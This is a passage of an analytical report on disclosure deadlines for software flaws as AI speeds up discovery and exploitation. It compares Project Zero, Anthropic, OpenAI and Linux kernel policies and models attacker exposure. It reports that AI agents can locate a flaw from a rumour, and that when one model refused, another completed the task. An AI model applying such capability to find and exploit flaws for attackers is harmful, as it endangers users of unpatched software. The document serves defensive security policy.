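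Silvanovich argues that the 30 days allowed for installing patches no longer served their purpose, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She calls assuming no delay between patch and exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". This model fits the fastest laboratory results, but Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the patched flaws in Anthropic's test. Published details might still have helped an attacker exploit those flaws.

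The new rule also saves work. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public tracker of its reports, shows how much faster vendors will have to resolve flaws. It lists 46 flaws reported in 2026, at least 90 days before 3 November. Vendors resolved 37 (80%) within 90 days, 21 (46%) within 60 and 15 (33%) within 30. Six were still open on 3 November, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

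The vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, so some could probably have been faster. Samsung resolved five flaws on the same day, 6 October, after 64 to 77 days, which suggests that fixes were waiting for a scheduled release. Developers of the font library FreeType needed at most four days for each of their four flaws. The tracker gives the date when a fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 flaws that vendors had resolved, so it rarely shows the delay that early notice was meant to shorten.

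### How long secrecy should last

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) treated the disclosure deadline as an economic choice. A vendor does not bear the full cost of attacks on its customers, so it usually patches more slowly than would be best for everyone. A shorter embargo pushes the vendor to patch sooner, but if it misses the deadline, attackers get the details before users get a patch. The best embargo length balances faster patching against that risk.

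That balance depends on how often attackers find a secret flaw themselves, how long they need to exploit a published one and how fast vendors can write fixes. Suppose that before AI, attackers had a 0.1% chance per day of finding a given secret flaw and needed 30 days to exploit a published one, and that with AI they have a 1% chance per day and can exploit a published flaw immediately. The table gives the average number of days attackers could use the flaw before a patch existed.

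| Deadline and vendor's response | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, patched on day 90 | 4 days | 31 days |
| 30 days, patched on day 30 | 0.4 days | 4 days |
| 30 days, still patched on day 90 | 32 days | 64 days |

Before AI, the shorter disclosure deadline reduces exposure by less than four days if the vendor meets it and adds 28 days if the vendor doesn't. It therefore reduces average exposure only if at least 89% of vendors meet the deadline. With AI, that threshold falls to 56%.

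All of that shift comes from easier discovery. If attackers could exploit published flaws immediately but still had only a 0.1% daily chance of finding secret ones, 94% of vendors would have to speed up, a larger share than before AI. Faster exploit writing by itself is therefore an argument against publishing unpatched flaws sooner. The case for a 30-day deadline depends on attackers rediscovering secret flaws more easily, and on AI helping vendors write fixes in time.

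The vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that shortening the deadline immediately would expose flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that developers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones that had no deadline, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline would stop trying. For these reasons, Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

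### What agents can do with a rumour

An embargo can also fail because a hint gets out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises an August 2026 account of such a case by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Developers had shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw it addressed. Such probes would normally take a few days to arrive.

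Madhavapeddy then found that his own agents could locate the flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about. An attacker who had heard the same rumour could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch. One company's model refused the task, but another company's model completed it.

This is one developer's experience, not a measured rate. The published summary does not give the number of attempts or false leads, and a maintainer can recognise the right answer more easily than an outsider can. The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment with the agents, because a probe is not a break-in and websites receive automated probes all the time. Their timing means little without a count of similar probes on an ordinary day.

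A controlled test could show how much a rumour helps agents find a flaw. Researchers could give agents a true hint about some old flaws, a false hint about others and no hint about the rest, then compare how often they find the real flaw. If agents succeed nearly as often without a hint, the danger comes from how easily they find flaws, and keeping rumours quiet would achieve little.

Willison agrees with Madhavapeddy that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with open-source embargoes, and calls for new processes. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) makes the stronger claim that "a mere rumor" of an exploit is enough for an agent to find it, but one case is not enough to support that as a general rule.

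Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something worth examining. GitHub used to assign the project's CVE identifiers in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so Craig-Wood has to release patches without them.

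That delay would worsen the dating problem in series that count from the CVE record, such as the Zero Day Clock. If records start to appear three weeks later than before, the measured time to exploit falls by three weeks, so a backlog at GitHub would look like attackers getting much faster. Craig-Wood's figures cover one project, but GitHub could publish the delay for every project.

### The Linux kernel's rule for flaws found with AI

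The kernel developers have gone further than Project Zero. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel documentation's guide to reporting flaws, tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such flaws at about the same time, often on the same day. The guide says reporters should not publish the code that triggers the flaw but can mention that they have it.

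The rule came with a test version of Linux 7.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds, the kernel's creator, as saying that duplicate reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He argues that private lists make the problem worse because reporters cannot see that someone else has already found the flaw.

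These duplicates are the best public evidence that AI has made rediscovery common. But they come from people who report what they find, and attackers may search other code or use other models. The kernel team also has not published a count of them. If Madhavapeddy is right, the team's rule carries a risk too, because a public description without the triggering code may be all an agent needs. The developers argue that secrecy has already failed for these flaws, so they would rather work on the fix in the open.

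The Linux kernel's embargo on a flaw that is still secret starts when a fix is ready and lasts up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. It may be used only to coordinate testing and large releases. Project Zero's deadline starts when the flaw is reported, so it also limits the time for writing the fix.

### How AI companies disclose what their models find

Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company's old policy assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw. The company now sees others find the same flaws more often as models improve.

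| Organisation | Deadline for publication | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | No separate wait |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | Usually until the vendor agrees |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a vendor that is making progress ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also promises to include a suggested patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator, a role CERT/CC often plays. Maintainers previously had 30 days to reply, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*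 (Zorz, 2026).

Google and Anthropic disagree about the value of secrecy after a patch is released. Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days to give users time to install the fix, but Google's Silvanovich says this no longer works. Both could be right, because withholding details does little against an attacker with a capable agent but may still slow down one who would simply copy a published exploit.

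They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm attackers can do with it, but not whether they will find it. Expected harm depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows, so a shorter deadline for severe flaws makes sense if the severity ratings are reliable. But they may not be. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers rated only about half of the findings high or critical, far fewer than Claude did. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so many flaws that Claude rates as urgent could get a 45-day deadline.

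OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) leaves publication mostly to the vendor. OpenAI keeps reports private by default but can publish if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor cannot be reached or fails to act with "appropriate diligence". Having no fixed deadline avoids exposing unpatched flaws just because a date has passed, but it also puts less pressure on slow vendors.

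A stated deadline does not always determine when details appear. VulnCheck pointed out in June that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings already past its 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Researchers studying the new policy's effect should therefore use actual publication dates.

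Strictly enforcing a 30-day disclosure deadline could expose many users. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects. Many of the reports were recent, but if maintainers keep working at that pace, many flaws will become public under the deadline before they are patched.

Anthropic could measure the rediscovery rate on which its argument depends. Its disclosure dashboard publicly lists 7,349 findings, each with a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check the details once Anthropic publishes them. When somebody else publishes one of these flaws first, Anthropic could reveal the matching entry and its date. The share of secret findings that others publish each month would give a minimum rate, because it would miss attackers who tell nobody. The measurement would also rely on dates from Anthropic's own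 records.

Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 on a single date for all vendors and severities, so its tracker should show whether vendors then fix vulnerabilities faster.

### Other ways to change the timetable

Shorter embargoes act on the time from report to fix. Other proposals act on later stages, or try to find flaws before attackers do.

| Change | Interval it affects | Cost to maintainers | Cost to users |
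|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter embargoes | Shortens report to fix | Less time for each report | Public flaws without patches if the vendor is late |
| Private fixes until release | Shortens the patch gap | Fewer reviewers and separate private code | More risk of a faulty fix |
| Less detail in advisories | Meant to lengthen disclosure to exploit | More questions to answer privately | Harder to judge urgency |
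| Weekly releases | Shortens the patch gap | Less time for testing | More restarts |
| Early access for defenders | Brings discovery forward | More reports to handle | Later help for software outside the programme |

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Barth and colleagues did in 2011. In the mail-server example, the fix was public for 23 days before users could install it. If an agent had built an exploit one day after the fix appeared, the small office would have been exposed for 62 days. If the developers had instead published the fix, advisory and release together on 22 April, it would have been exposed for 39 days.

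The kernel developers prefer to handle most bugs publicly. They argue in their documentation that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it can test less and may overlook legitimate uses of the code. Private work can also leak, as the PHP fixes did. Secrecy ends with the release, when attackers can compare the old and new versions. Ament and colleagues expect closed-source software to lose some of its protection too, as models get better at reading compiled programs.

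Vague advisories once gave users of closed-source software some extra time, but in open-source projects the fix itself usually shows what was wrong. PentesterLab (2026) argues that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into exploits, although it still thinks defenders have the advantage. If so, vague wording would slow attackers only a little, and administrators would lose information that helps them decide what to patch or check for a break-in.

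Madhavapeddy's experience also raises the question of whether Project Zero's early notices are still harmless, as Willis judged them to be in 2025, when agents were much weaker. On 3 November Project Zero's tracker listed 33 open reports about Apple software, 25 of them about image codecs, the code that reads picture files. These notices are far less specific than a description of a flaw, and Apple's codecs are an obvious target anyway, but the controlled test of rumours described above could check whether the notices are still harmless.

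Firefox and Chrome now both ship weekly updates. Suppose a fix enters the public code at a random point between releases and attackers need 12 hours to exploit it. With a release every four weeks, attackers have a working exploit for an average of 13.5 days before users can update. Weekly releases cut this to three days, and daily releases would cut it to three hours. Ament and colleagues support faster releases but warn that a week may still be too long, since their own exploits took less than two days.

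More frequent releases do not speed up every step. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026) lists testing, review by partners such as mobile carriers, and restarting the updated system among the causes of delay. She encourages vendors to build a separate emergency system that can deliver a few urgent fixes much faster than the normal process. This would require fewer restarts than shipping everything daily, but the vendor would still have to recognise which flaws are urgent. Google says it wants to speed up every stage for Chrome, including the final browser restart that applies the update.

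Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders strong models before attackers have similar ones. Those defenders can then fix flaws before any patch or advisory reveals them. Critics object that this leaves out smaller organisations. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in May that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic loosened its rules that month.

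Small projects that receive findings may still lack access to the model that produced them. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog quotes Madhavapeddy asking for Glasswing access for the OCaml team. Anthropic now offers maintainers of critical open-source projects free scans with its strongest models, through a service called OSS Scanner. The findings go straight to the maintainers without human review, the step that limits Anthropic's own reporting, so maintainers have to weed out the false alarms themselves. The new deadlines do not cover these findings, and Zorz notes that Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to them.
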